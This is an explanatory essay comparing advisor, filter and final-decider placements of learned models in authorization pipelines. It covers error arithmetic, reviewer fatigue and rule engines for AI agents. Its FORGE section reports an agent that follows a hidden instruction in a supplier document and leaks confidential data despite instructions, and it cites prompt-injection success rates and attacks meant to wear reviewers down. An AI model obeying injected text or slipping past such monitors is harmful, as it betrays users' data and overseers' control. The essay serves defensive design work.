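# Advisor, Filter or Final Decider: Where to Put a Learned Model in an Authorization Pipeline

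## The three placements and how to compare them

An authorization pipeline is the ordered series of steps that turns a request into an approval, a refusal or a further check. Banks run one for card payments, insurers for medical treatments, social networks for posts, and software companies for the commands that an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks by itself, using other software) wants to execute. Organisations used to rely entirely on people and written rules for these decisions, but many now add a learned model, a program whose behaviour comes from fitting examples rather than from written rules. They then have to choose whether to use the model's answer as advice, as a way of sorting requests, or as the final decision. The same model with the same error rates gives quite different results in these roles. Fairly simple arithmetic explains much of the difference, and the rest arises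 because people check less well in some arrangements than in others.

### One request from start to finish

*Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) traces an AI agent's request to send an email on someone's behalf through an authorization layer built by the vendor Faramesh Labs. The layer first rewrites the request into a standard form, so that three differently typed versions of the same email become identical. The request then goes to the policy decision point, the component that returns "permit", "deny" or, as in this trace, "defer", which holds the email until a person approves it. The layer logs the request, the policy version and the decision. Each log entry includes a fingerprint of the previous one, so that later tampering can be detected.

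The policy enforcement point, here the program that sends mail, carries out the decision. It sends an email only if it receives a signed approval tied to that exact email. If any part of the system breaks down, the email is not sent, which engineers call failing closed. Someone whose request fails may have a right of appeal, and whoever hears the appeal needs the log to reconstruct what happened. The automated steps took a median of 2.2 milliseconds on one workstation, so almost any delay a user notices comes from the human approval.

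The design depends on every protected operation passing a check at the enforcement point, which security engineers call complete mediation. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, point out that agents make this harder because one action by an agent can affect several tools and outside services. They also separate information from authority. A document that the agent reads may supply the recipient's address, but it cannot authorize the agent to send anything. A model's risk score is likewise only information until a designer connects it to the enforcement point.

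*AI Is Not Your Policy Engine (And That's a Good Thing)*, a December 2025 essay, argues that a large language model should never serve as the policy decision point, because authorization requires the same answer every time and such models do not guarantee it. The argument is strong when someone has already decided who may do what and the pipeline only has to look it up. It is weaker for a question like whether a card payment is fraudulent, because no policy document lists the answers and human reviewers are not perfectly consistent either.

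### Advisor, filter, final decider

An advisor gives a score or a recommendation, and a person or a fixed rule decides every request. A filter decides some requests on its own and sends the rest to a person or a slower program for a further check. A final decider's answer takes effect with no further check before the action. A model is still a final decider if its answers can be appealed or audited later, because those reviews happen after the answer takes effect.

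Filters are easy to misdescribe. An organisation whose model approves 99% of requests and passes 1% to staff can truthfully report that humans review the suspicious cases. But the model is the final decider for the other 99%, which nobody sees before they take effect. "Human in the loop" therefore means little without the escalation rate, which is the share of requests that the model sends to a person or a slower check.

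Many filters also let the model give only one answer on its own, usually approval. Fixed rules can do the same sorting but both approve and deny. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes an "approval gate" in which deny rules block dangerous actions, allow rules pass low-risk ones, and a person reviews the rest. Designers sort the actions by whether they can be undone and how much damage a mistake would do.

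Research on automation offers a finer way to describe the three placements. Sheridan and Verplank's ladder had ten levels of automation. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) instead divides the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. Each function can be anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic. An advisor automates the analysis and leaves the selection to somebody else, while a final decider automates the selection too. A filter has no single rating because its level changes from one request to the next. The paper also warns that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity", which is more useful for comparing placements than the scale is.

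### The arithmetic

Let N be the number of requests and p the base rate, the share of requests that are harmful or unauthorized. The model flags a share s of the harmful requests, so its false negative rate (the share it lets through) is 1 − s. It also flags a share f of the legitimate requests, so its false positive rate is f. A reviewer who sees a flagged harmful request recognises it as harmful with probability h.

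The model flags Nps harmful requests and N(1 − p)f legitimate ones. A filter that approves everything else and sends the flagged requests to a person therefore needs

N[ps + (1 − p)f] reviews.

The pipeline stops a harmful request only if the model flags it and the reviewer then recognises it, which happens with probability sh. So the filter lets through

Np(1 − sh) harmful requests.

A final decider refuses every request it flags. It lets through Np(1 − s) harmful requests and blocks N(1 − p)f legitimate ones, and it needs no reviews.

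As a hypothetical example, suppose that 10 of 10,000 requests (0.1%) are harmful. The model flags 90% of the harmful requests and 0.5% of the legitimate ones, and the reviewer recognises 60% of the harmful requests that are flagged. In the advisor placement, suppose that the reviewer looks at all 10,000 requests with the model's flags beside them, and also catches 5% of the harmful requests that the model missed.

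| Placement | Reviews | Harmful requests that pass | Legitimate requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor | 10,000 | about 4.6 | 0 |
| Filter | 59 | 4.6 | 0 |
| Final decider | 0 | 1 | about 50 |

The zeros in the last column are generous, since they assume a reviewer who never refuses a legitimate request.

Only nine of the 59 flagged requests (15%) are harmful. The model classifies 99.5% of legitimate requests correctly, but most of its flags are still false alarms because legitimate requests outnumber harmful ones by about a thousand to one. The share of flags that are correct depends more on the base rate than on the quality of the model. If 1% of requests were harmful, the same model would flag about 140, and roughly two-thirds of those flags would be correct. At 0.01%, it would flag 51, and on average fewer than one would be correct.

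The override rate, the share of a model's warnings that the person deciding sets aside, is also hard to interpret when few warnings are correct. Managers often treat a high rate as a sign of careless staff, but a perfect reviewer in the example would set aside 50 of the 59 warnings, or 85%. The reviewer who misses four in ten harmful requests would set aside about 54, or 91%, so the override rate alone hardly distinguishes the two.

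The filter lets more harm through than the final decider does, because the human reviewer sees only requests that the model would have refused and can change the outcome only by releasing some of them. In the example, review frees 50 legitimate requests and, by mistake, 3.6 harmful ones. A person can catch harm that the model missed only by checking requests the model would have approved. If the model refused requests alone and a person checked everything else, the 5% catch rate on unflagged harm would reduce the number of harmful requests getting through from 1 to 0.95, and the organisation would pay for 9,941 reviews.

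The advisor has much the same problem. Its reviewer does 9,941 more reviews than the filter's but catches only 0.05 more harmful requests on average. Even perfect review of the unflagged requests would catch only one more, because only one of them is harmful. An advisor therefore makes sense only if the model misses many harmful requests, the law requires a human decision, or the reviewer knows things the model does not.

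The formulas treat s as fixed, which is too optimistic when someone is trying to get past the model. An attacker who learns what the model approves will send more of it. If s drops from 90% to 50%, the final decider lets through five harmful requests instead of one, and the filter lets through seven instead of 4.6. The organisation's own tests, which use last year's attacks, may still show 90%.

### When to block and when to escalate

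Whether 50 freed requests justify 3.6 released harms depends on what each mistake costs. Let B be the cost of wrongly blocking a legitimate request, H the cost of missing a harmful one, and q the probability that the request at hand is harmful. Blocking it costs (1 − q)B on average, and allowing it costs qH. Blocking is therefore cheaper when qH > (1 − q)B, which rearranges to

q > B/(B + H).

If a missed harm is 99 times as bad as a wrong block, the pipeline should block anything with more than a 1% chance of being harmful. If the two are equally bad, the threshold is 50%.

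In the invented example, 15% of flagged requests are harmful, so the rule favours refusing them all over approving them all if a missed harm is more than about 5.5 times as bad as a wrong block. Adding the reviewer prevents 50 wrong blocks but allows 3.6 more missed harms and takes the reviewer's time. Even if reviews took no time, the final decider would be better than the filter if a missed harm were more than about 14 times as bad as a wrong block. These comparisons assume that somebody can put B and H on one scale, which is a strong assumption when a wrong block hurts a patient or a customer and a missed harm hurts the organisation.

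Escalation adds a third option, which has its own loss. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) derives the optimal rule for a pattern-recognition system that may decline to answer, which is to abstain when the expected loss from its best answer exceeds the loss from abstaining. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the rule for two possible answers. If any error has a loss of 1 and a referral has a loss of c, the system should refer every case whose probability lies between c and 1 − c. At c = 0.2, it answers alone only when it is more than 80% sure. Above c = 0.5, it never refers a case, because a random guess has a lower expected loss than a referral.

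In authorization, the two errors are rarely equally harmful. Let q be the probability that a request is harmful, H the cost of allowing a harmful request, B the cost of blocking a legitimate one, and R the cost of a review. If the reviewer is always right, escalation has the lowest expected cost when R is below both qH and (1 − q)B, that is, when q lies between R/H and 1 − R/B. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) tests rules of this type on a model that predicts when the Columbia River is too warm for salmon. Its illustrative costs are 100 for a missed warm day, 3 for a false alarm and 1 for an expert review. With these costs, the model may declare a day safe only if its chance of being wrong is at most 1%, but it may declare a day too warm with a chance of error of up to a third, so the two answers need different confidence thresholds. Unequal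 costs are also a reason to let a model make only one of the two decisions alone. If missed harm is the worse error, the costs favor letting the model refuse alone and making approval harder, which is the reverse of the usual arrangement.

Real reviewers make mistakes, and the comparison should count the expected loss from those mistakes against escalation. Yu and colleagues show that review raises accuracy only if the reviewer is more accurate than the model on the escalated cases. For their river model, the reviewer had to be right 93% of the time to break even. A simulated reviewer who was right 90% of the time lowered the whole system's accuracy from 92.7% to 91.3%, and one who was right 95% of the time raised it to 93.6%. However, accuracy is a poor guide when some errors are much worse than others. In the email-sized example above, the mediocre reviewer cuts total errors from 51 to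 4.6 but still makes the outcome worse if a missed harm is severe enough.

All these rules need a trustworthy q. Chow's rule assumes true probabilities, and *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) warns against applying it to scores estimated from data. In practice, it can still work fairly well with such scores. On the familiar river, the plain confidence rule had a loss of 0.42 review units a day, against 0.57 for a more elaborate estimate of the model's risk of error, although the elaborate estimate had the lower loss with six of twelve other models.

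Unfamiliar cases are the harder problem. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish ambiguity, where a case falls between two known answers, from novelty, where it resembles nothing in the training data. A model can be confidently wrong about a novel case, so a filter that escalates only low-confidence requests may approve an attack that nobody has tried before. A separate novelty check helps, but it can flag too much. When Yu and colleagues moved their system to ten other river stations, its novelty check flagged every day at every station, so the filter sent everything to review.

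Two of the supposed constants also vary. Reviewers have queues, so *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) makes the cost of escalating depend on the current load. When load is high, R rises and the best threshold shifts. The harm from an unreviewed action can also grow when later actions build on it. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) study this with a small model in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*. If errors do not spread, the lowest-cost policy is to review every action when the expected harm of an action exceeds the cost of a review, and otherwise to review none. If errors do spread, reviewing only some actions can have the lowest cost. With harm at 80% of the review cost and their assumed rate of spread, the lowest-cost policy leaves only 8% of actions unreviewed. They chose these parameters for illustration and say nobody has yet measured them in a real deployment.

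### Why the reviewer's detection rate moves

The worked example's least realistic assumption is that h = 60% for both the advisor and the filter. How well a person detects harm depends on what the model shows them, how many requests they receive, and what share of those requests are harmful. The model's placement determines all three.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output, or rely on its lack of a warning, despite other available evidence. Researchers first described it in aviation, and the review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment that has since measured it among radiologists. It produces errors of commission, where a person follows a wrong recommendation, and errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* traces this distinction to work by Parasuraman and Riley in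 1997. To account for omission errors, the example gave the advisor's reviewer only a 5% chance of catching harmful requests the model hadn't flagged. Although the model is officially only an advisor on those requests, the missing flag works as a clearance in practice.

Reviewers can weaken the bias by making their own judgment before they see the model's recommendation. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* reports a 2026 randomized experiment in which trainee teachers who did this were less likely to follow a bad suggestion from the AI. A pipeline could use this approach for 59 reviews a day, but at 10,000 it would lose most of the time the model was supposed to save.

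Approval fatigue is the decline in scrutiny when a person must answer many similar approval requests. The AI companies Anthropic and Perplexity have both called it a core vulnerability of human oversight, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) provides early evidence of it in software work, finding that most reviewers whose approval rate changed came to approve more often. The number of requests is only part of the cause. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes a prompt for permission to run a routine-looking setup script, where approval authorizes whatever code the script contains. A user who cannot tell from the prompt what will happen gains little by reading it carefully, so clicking "approve" is not unreasonable.

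Reviewer fatigue can also distort what the model learns. Some permission systems use a user's past approvals to learn which requests to approve automatically. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review under time pressure, so repeated approvals may reflect habit or deadlines rather than growing trust. A filter trained on those approvals would keep approving requests that users had accepted without careful review. Attackers may exploit the same weakness. The Singapore Consensus cites work by Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers down or show them harmless-looking summaries.

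The low-prevalence effect has the best evidence of the three. People who search for something miss it more often when it is rare. In one artificial baggage-screening task, described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, cutting the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the miss rate. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. They found that when targets were rare, searchers demanded more evidence before reporting one, a very large shift of 1.8 standard deviations, but their ability to tell targets from harmless items did not change reliably. Professional screeners and radiologists showed no reliable advantage over novices. Attention may also contribute, since Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute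 most of the misses in their 60-person experiment to drifting thoughts.

This gives the filter an advantage that the arithmetic leaves out, because the filter raises the share of harmful requests the reviewer sees from 0.1% to 15%. With the advisor, the reviewer still sees ten harmful requests among 10,000. If that reviewer's detection rate on flagged harm fell from 60% to 30%, about 7.3 of the ten harmful requests would get through, compared with 4.6 with the filter, and the reviewer would do 170 times as much work. The 30% is only an illustration, since the flags would make the drop smaller by directing the reviewer's attention to a small group of requests.

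The laboratory figures may overstate the effect in a working pipeline. Caruso and colleagues found a larger effect when participants learned after each trial whether they had been right, and reviewers seldom get feedback that quickly. Smaller studies also reported larger effects, which may reflect selective publication. In some classification tasks without feedback, the effect even reverses, and people begin to apply the rare category too broadly. The experiments also used images and displays, so applying the result to payment records or shell commands is an extrapolation, though a plausible one. It still seems clear that urging reviewers to be careful will not fix the problem, since *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the effect as stubborn after years of attempts to reduce it.

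### Do people with AI beat the better of the two?

A common defence of the advisor is that a person and a model together will do better than either alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tested this using 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The paper reports each comparison as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation.

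In a meta-analysis, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The loss was slightly larger (g = −0.27) for decision tasks, where participants chose among fixed options, and these are the tasks closest to authorization. In more than 95% of the systems, the human made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so the meta-analysis is very nearly a test of the advisor placement.

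The average combines two opposite effects. When people alone outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). One experiment in the collection shows both patterns with the same design. People scored 55% at spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI 73% and the pair 69%. People scored 81% at classifying birds, the AI 73% and the pair 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. If so, an advisor helps most when the reviewer is already better than the model, and does the most harm when the model is strong enough to be considered for deciding alone.

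For a while it was unclear how far this extends to newer systems. *Confirmation bias*, a 2025 paper on overseeing AI, noted that the overall loss disappeared when the analysis covered only studies from 2022 and 2023. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to search for papers, read them and extract the data. The October 2026 run covers 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier set. People with AI again beat people alone (g = 0.53) and again fell short of the better of the two (g = −0.35), although the second result rests on only 171 comparisons. The team checked the automated extraction on small samples, and results varied widely between experiments. Still, the two largely separate sets of studies agree on both results.

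These averages may not apply directly to authorization, because they mostly measure performance on laboratory tasks, where nobody is trying to fool the system. The 2024 paper also acknowledges that an organisation may keep a person in charge for legal or ethical reasons that a performance score does not capture. Still, the results undercut the assumption that giving a human the final say automatically improves decisions.

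These studies contain much less evidence about filters. Only three of the 106 experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the machine in advance, and their average gain (g = 0.22) was not distinguishable from zero. In the 2026 update, some division of labour was associated with better results compared with both people alone and the better of person or machine alone. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this association as a hypothesis to test in controlled experiments, because studies that divide the work may differ from the others in many other ways.

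## Computer access control: fixed rules decide, and the model drafts, predicts or scores

Shared computers have nearly always used fixed rules to decide who may open a file or run a command. James Anderson set the standard for the mechanism that applies these rules in a 1972 planning study for the US Air Force. His "reference monitor" must check every attempt to reach protected data, be tamper-proof, and be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

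The size requirement is the hardest for a learned model to meet. Engineers can test a neural network on many requests, but they can't work out how it will answer the rest by reading its billions of parameters. A rule engine is a short program by comparison, and people can read its rules. Designers have therefore mostly left the decision to fixed rules and used learned models for tasks such as drafting rules, predicting what a user would decide, or scoring how risky a request looks.

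Many rule engines use attribute-based rules, which decide from facts about the user, the action, the resource and the circumstances instead of from a list of names. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, gives an example in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore adds quality evaluations and policy controls*. In simplified form, it is:

```
permit (principal, action == "process_refund", resource)
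when { principal.role == "refund-agent" && input.amount < 200 };
```

The principal is whoever makes the request, so this rule lets anyone with the refund-agent role refund less than $200. The rule is written in Cedar, a language that AWS developed and released as open source.

The role comes from a signed sign-in token, which an AI agent acting for the user can't alter. The amount comes from the agent's own request, which is safe here because the refund tool pays whatever amount the request contains, so an agent that understates it just pays out less. A rule that depended on the agent's stated reason for the refund would be much weaker, since nothing ensures that the reason is true.

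### The model drafts the rule

AgentCore is AWS's service for running AI agents. Its policy feature places a gateway between the agents and their tools, and became generally available in March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). An administrator can write the gateway's rules in Cedar or describe them in English.

AWS's *Getting started with Policy in AgentCore* gives the example "Only allow refunds under 1000 dollars". A language model translates this sentence into Cedar, using the gateway's descriptions of its tools. The tutorial's hand-written rule for the same limit permits the refund tool when `context.input.amount < 1000`.

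AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes two automatic checks that the draft then goes through. One compares the draft with a schema, a list of the tools that exist and the inputs they accept. The other, Cedar Analysis, converts the rule into a mathematical formula and checks whether it permits everything, refuses everything or contains conditions that can never hold. If either check finds a problem, the model gets the findings and tries again. When the administrator attaches the rule to a gateway, Cedar Analysis also examines the whole set of rules for conflicts.

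The Cedar policy engine enforces this rule without a language model. According to AWS's *Policy Overview*, the gateway combines the user's sign-in token with the agent's tool call to form a Cedar request, and the engine compares that request with every rule. It allows the request only if at least one "permit" rule matches and no "forbid" rule does. In the tutorial, the engine allows a $500 refund and refuses a $2,000 one.

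The schema check and Cedar Analysis catch different kinds of drafting errors. If the model invents a tool called `refund_customer`, the schema check catches it. If the model writes that a customer's tier must be both gold and platinum, when the administrator meant either, Cedar Analysis reports that the rule can never permit anything. But if the model writes 10,000 instead of 1,000, the rule is still valid and passes both checks.

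The word "only" can be ambiguous in an instruction such as "allow only refunds under $1,000." A rule permitting refunds under $1,000 works as a cap as long as no other rule permits larger ones. If a colleague later adds a rule letting managers make any refund, a manager's $5,000 refund goes through. A firm cap needs a rule forbidding refunds of $1,000 or more. The instruction fits both versions, and analyzing the Cedar policy can't establish which one the administrator wanted.

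People therefore find errors of meaning when they read the rule, during a trial, or after something has gone wrong. AWS's *StartPolicyGeneration* advises users to review generated rules and test them in log-only mode, in which the engine records its decisions without enforcing them. Such a trial will show if a rule blocks ordinary work, but is less likely to show if it permits a rare and harmful request, because that request might not occur during the trial.

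In this role the model is an advisor, but the person reviews one rule instead of thousands of requests, which avoids most approval fatigue. However, one careless approval applies to every later request that matches the rule. AWS reports that the automatic checks significantly improve the accuracy of drafts but gives no figures, so it is hard to know how many errors the reviewer still has to catch.

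### Rules that take account of earlier actions

Cedar evaluates each request separately, so an agent barred from making a $2,000 refund could make four refunds of $500, and each would pass. In the summer of 2026 AWS released Dogwood, an extension of Cedar whose rules can refer to what an agent has already done. A Dogwood rule can require an approval in the previous 30 minutes or cap the total that an agent transfers in 12 hours.

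These rules are harder to draft. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* discusses a bank's rule that limits the total amount "transferred" in 12 hours. It is unclear whether that total should include attempts that failed or are still under way. AWS's drafting tool counts every attempt, which is the safer choice. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) gives an example in which an agent sends three $2,000 transfers at the same moment under a $5,000 cap. A rule that counts only completed transfers allows all three, while a rule that counts attempts blocks the third.

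Dogwood also lacks some of Cedar's advantages. Cedar Analysis doesn't work on rules about history, and the engine now depends on a complete and trustworthy log of past events. Each rule applies only within a single session, so a customer with several sessions open at once could exceed a daily limit without breaking any rule.

FORGE, a research system formerly called the Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems, keeps a graph in which each message, tool call and result points to the later events it may have influenced. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a supplier's document containing a hidden instruction, opens a confidential file, and then tries to email an outsider. Sending an email is normally harmless, so a check of the email tool alone would find nothing wrong. Just before the email goes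 out, FORGE traces the graph backwards, and a rule blocks the email if the trace reaches both untrusted text and confidential data.

The rules are written in Datalog, a logic language developed for databases. Datalog suits this job because it can follow chains of any length, in which each event is tainted because it depends on another tainted event. It also always reaches an answer on a finite set of facts.

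In a small test of this scenario, an agent leaked data in all five trials despite instructions not to. With FORGE, it leaked nothing in any of the three configurations tested and still completed the legitimate task every time. In a system of several agents that searched drug-safety records, there were 40 unauthorized accesses across 15 trials without FORGE. FORGE eliminated them all, and every final answer was still correct. It increased the average run time from 59 to 67 seconds, mainly because blocked agents had to obtain approval and try again.

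Blocking an action can help an agent finish its work, because FORGE returns the reason for the refusal. On airline tasks from the customer-service benchmark τ²-Bench, average success across three frontier models rose from 74.7% to 81.5%, though the Gemini model's rate fell slightly.

The results on AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, give a better idea of the drawbacks. All four agents compared used GPT-4o and a simple built-in defense that repeats the user's request after each batch of tool results.

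| Added protection | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks completed when not under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% |
| A language model picks the allowed tools from the user's request | 3.1% | 73.4% |
| FORGE, blocking important actions after any untrusted text | 0.6% | 33.2% |
| FORGE, checking what the user asked for and where each input came from | 0.9% | 62.5% |

The last row is the version of FORGE that Palumbo and colleagues favor. It stops 2.2 more attacks per hundred than the model-picked list of tools, but completes 10.9 fewer legitimate tasks per hundred. If attackers target one task in a hundred, the extra protection is worthwhile only when a successful attack does about 500 times as much harm as a failed task. That may well be true of a bank transfer, but probably not of a restaurant booking. The comparison uses one standard attack, and an attacker who studied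 either defense might do better against it.

FORGE's formal guarantee holds only if every relevant action passes through the monitor, the recorded events are accurate, and the rules express what their author wanted. On the AgentDojo benchmark, the attacks that still had an effect worked through the agent's final written reply, which the monitor did not check. A language model can also translate English instructions into Datalog for FORGE, but the translation is not guaranteed to be correct.

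### The model predicts what the user would decide

A model can draft a rule only if somebody knows what the rule is, and phone owners deciding whether an app may see their contacts often have no rule in mind. A model might instead predict their answer so they don't have to decide. Groschupp, Lain and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?*, asked 307 people in the US and UK to describe their privacy preferences in a few sentences. The participants then made 14,682 decisions on 111 tasks about whether well-known Android apps should get access to things like the camera, location or contacts. Six language models decided the same tasks without seeing anyone's preferences, and two of them did so again with each participant's statement.

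Without the statements, the best model, GPT-4.1, agreed with the majority of participants on 86% of tasks. But the majority is a doubtful standard, because most participants refused the request in only four of the six tasks where an app had no good reason to make it. GPT-4.1 refused all six, so its agreement score on these tasks was just 67%. Two other models refused only three. Groschupp and colleagues found that a plausible justification could change some models' decisions, for example that a booking app needs the user's location to offer location-based services.

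Adding the personal statements had a modest effect on average. GPT-4o's agreement with individual decisions rose from 66% to 70%, and the share of cases where it allowed something the user had refused fell from 16% to 10%. The conflict between personalization and safety appears mainly in the clearly unnecessary requests. The personal statements doubled the rate at which one model wrongly allowed these, from 4.4% to 8.8%. Participants allowed them 45% of the time, so a model that imitated participants perfectly would also allow 45%.

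In 611 cases where GPT-4o and a participant disagreed about whether to allow a request, 49% of responses favored the model's answer after the participant read its reasoning. People accepted a stricter answer about 60% of the time but a more permissive one only 27% of the time. This is encouraging for a cautious assistant, but the study can't show whether the model's reasoning was good or only persuasive. Automation bias could also explain why people deferred to the model, but not why they deferred more often to refusals.

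Groschupp and colleagues also tested GPT-4o as a filter. It could refuse a request on its own if it was at least 50% confident, but could allow one only if it was 100% confident. The user decided the rest. The model settled 64% of requests and never allowed anything the user had refused. However, in 30% of its decisions it refused something the user had allowed, which amounts to about 2,800 wrong refusals across the whole dataset if the user was always right. Its record of no wrong approvals is probably optimistic, because the researchers measured it on the same data they used to compare thresholds.

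A filter like this needs a model whose confidence reflects how much people agree with it. GPT-4o was more confident when more participants agreed with it (a correlation of 0.51). GPT-4.1 showed no such relationship, although it agreed with the majority more often, and the necessary probabilities were not available for GPT-5. Replacing a filter's model with a more capable one can therefore make the filter worse, unless someone checks the new model's confidence scores first.

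*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studies which personal data an AI agent may share while carrying out a task. Its predictor combines a language model that is given the user's past decisions with a method that uses the decisions of similar users. On data from 205 participants, it predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly. Accuracy was 66.9% with no history for the user, and one to four past queries raised it by 10.8%.

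Accuracy rose to 94.4% when only confident predictions were counted. The paper's introduction also gives a figure of 74.1%, but it is unclear whether this is the share of cases the model still decided or the share it escalated. The assistant therefore refers either about 26% or about 74% of requests to the user, and at the higher rate it would save the user little effort.

Even 94.4% accuracy is less reassuring for an agent than for a phone. If booking a trip takes ten separate data-sharing decisions and errors are independent, the agent would get all ten right about 20% of the time at 85.1% accuracy and about 56% of the time at 94.4%. Real errors probably cluster around certain people and topics, so more trips would be free of errors, but the rest would have more errors each.

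The two studies also make different assumptions about adversaries. Groschupp and colleagues assume that apps do not try to manipulate the model, so their figures don't measure resistance to prompt injection. Wu and colleagues assume that some tools are malicious, and they would deny the agent's language model direct access to their predictor. This prevents a hijacked agent from trying to persuade the predictor directly, but the agent could still make an unusual request look like a familiar one.

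### The model scores the risk

Many websites already use a learned score for risk-based sign-in. The system compares each attempt with the user's history, including the location, device, browser and time of day. If the score is low, the user needs only a password. A higher score triggers a second factor, such as a code sent to a phone, and a very high one may block the attempt.

One common way to calculate the score is to ask how unusual each feature is for this particular user:

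risk = ∏ₖ P(xₖ) / P(xₖ | user).

Here xₖ is one feature of the attempt, such as its country. P(xₖ) is how common that value is among all sign-ins, and P(xₖ | user) is how common it is in this user's history. Suppose 1% of all sign-ins come from a certain country, but for a user who has never signed in from there, the system estimates the probability at 0.05%. The country multiplies her risk score by 20. If she also uses a browser that is twice as common among all sign-ins as in her history, the score reaches 40. An attempt from her usual country on her usual laptop would score far below 1. Multiplying the factors assumes they are independent, which is only roughly true, since someone travelling abroad may well use a different device.

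This is a filter whose further check takes unusually little effort. The user confirms her own identity in a few seconds, so the site needs no reviewers and a false alarm does little harm. The site can therefore set a low threshold and challenge many legitimate users. Attackers respond by making their attempts look ordinary, for example by connecting through a computer in the victim's city. If that works, the model's score lets them skip the second factor, and the stolen password is enough to log in.

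The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) extends the idea to every request in its 2020 guidance *Zero Trust Architecture*. "Zero trust" means that users don't automatically get access because they are inside an organization's network. A policy engine decides each request using what NIST calls a trust algorithm. The algorithm's inputs include the request, the user's attributes and past behavior, the state of the device, the resource's requirements, and reports of current threats.

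The guidance allows different kinds of algorithms under this name. One type grants access only if the request meets a fixed list of conditions, like a Cedar rule. Another adds up weighted evidence and compares the total with a threshold. An algorithm may also evaluate each request by itself or consider recent activity. NIST's example is a personnel officer who normally opens 20 to 30 employee records a day and suddenly requests more than 100. Each request fits the officer's job, so only an algorithm that considers recent activity would detect the change. An organization can follow the guidance with a learned score or with no learned model at all.

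According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, a Dogwood rule can now also use a score from a separate learned model, such as an estimate of how likely a text is to be an attack. One of AWS's examples forbids an agent from filing a dispute if a detector's confidence that the description contains a Social Security number is at least 0.2. The rule is deterministic because the same score always leads to the same decision. But the detector is in effect the final decider on whether the description contains a Social Security number, so its errors can cause the engine to block or allow a filing wrongly.

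### Should a model be the decision point?

One advantage of fixed rules is that they give the same decision for the same inputs, so an investigator can rerun a disputed decision and find the rule responsible. A wrong rule will be wrong every time it applies, but an administrator can find and change it.

Rules also make changes easier to audit. In one of AWS's examples, a rule allows bulk discounts except on limited-edition products, and an editor limits the exception to orders of more than 200 units. The edit widens access, even though the added condition looks like a restriction. An order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount. Cedar Analysis proves that the new version is more permissive, but nobody can give a comparable proof for a retrained neural network.

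Speed is a weaker argument for fixed rules than it used to be. FORGE's monitor takes a median of 0.19 milliseconds to decide with 32 agents running at once, while a call to a language model often takes a second or more. This difference matters for a file server handling thousands of requests a second. Groschupp and colleagues point out that it matters much less for an agent that already spends several seconds planning each step.

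The strongest argument for letting fixed rules decide is probably that persuasion doesn't affect them. A Cedar rule about refunds compares an amount with a number, so a story about a sick relative can't change the result. A language model reads the story and any instructions an attacker has hidden in it, and either could affect its decision. The booking-app example shows that even an ordinary justification can get an app access it doesn't need.

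Some researchers would nevertheless replace the rules with a classifier trained on past access decisions. It predicts "permit" or "deny" from the attributes of a user and a resource, so administrators don't have to write and maintain thousands of rules. In experiments, such classifiers have often reproduced existing decisions accurately, including for unseen combinations of attributes. *LLMAC* (2026) proposes a language model as a single decision layer that also explains its answers.

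These classifiers have the weaknesses one would expect from the reference monitor's size requirement. An administrator who wants to withdraw one permission may have to retrain the model and then check that nothing else changed. If employees had more access than they needed, the classifier learns to keep granting it. Researchers have shown that small changes to a few attributes can turn a denial into a permission. The danger is greatest when users can edit those attributes, as with a job title in a staff directory, and much smaller when a separate system controls them. A language model's explanation helps a reader understand a decision, but it doesn't establish that the model would decide a similar case the same way.

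The main objection to fixed rules is that they express intent badly. AWS acknowledges that it can't turn "act in the customer's best financial interest" into a rule, because the phrase contains no condition for an engine to check. Zhou and Zhang describe a subtler failure. A user allows an agent to send a particular summary to Alice, but the system issues the agent a general credential for sending mail. The mail server would check that credential correctly and still deliver the summary if the agent addressed it to Bob.

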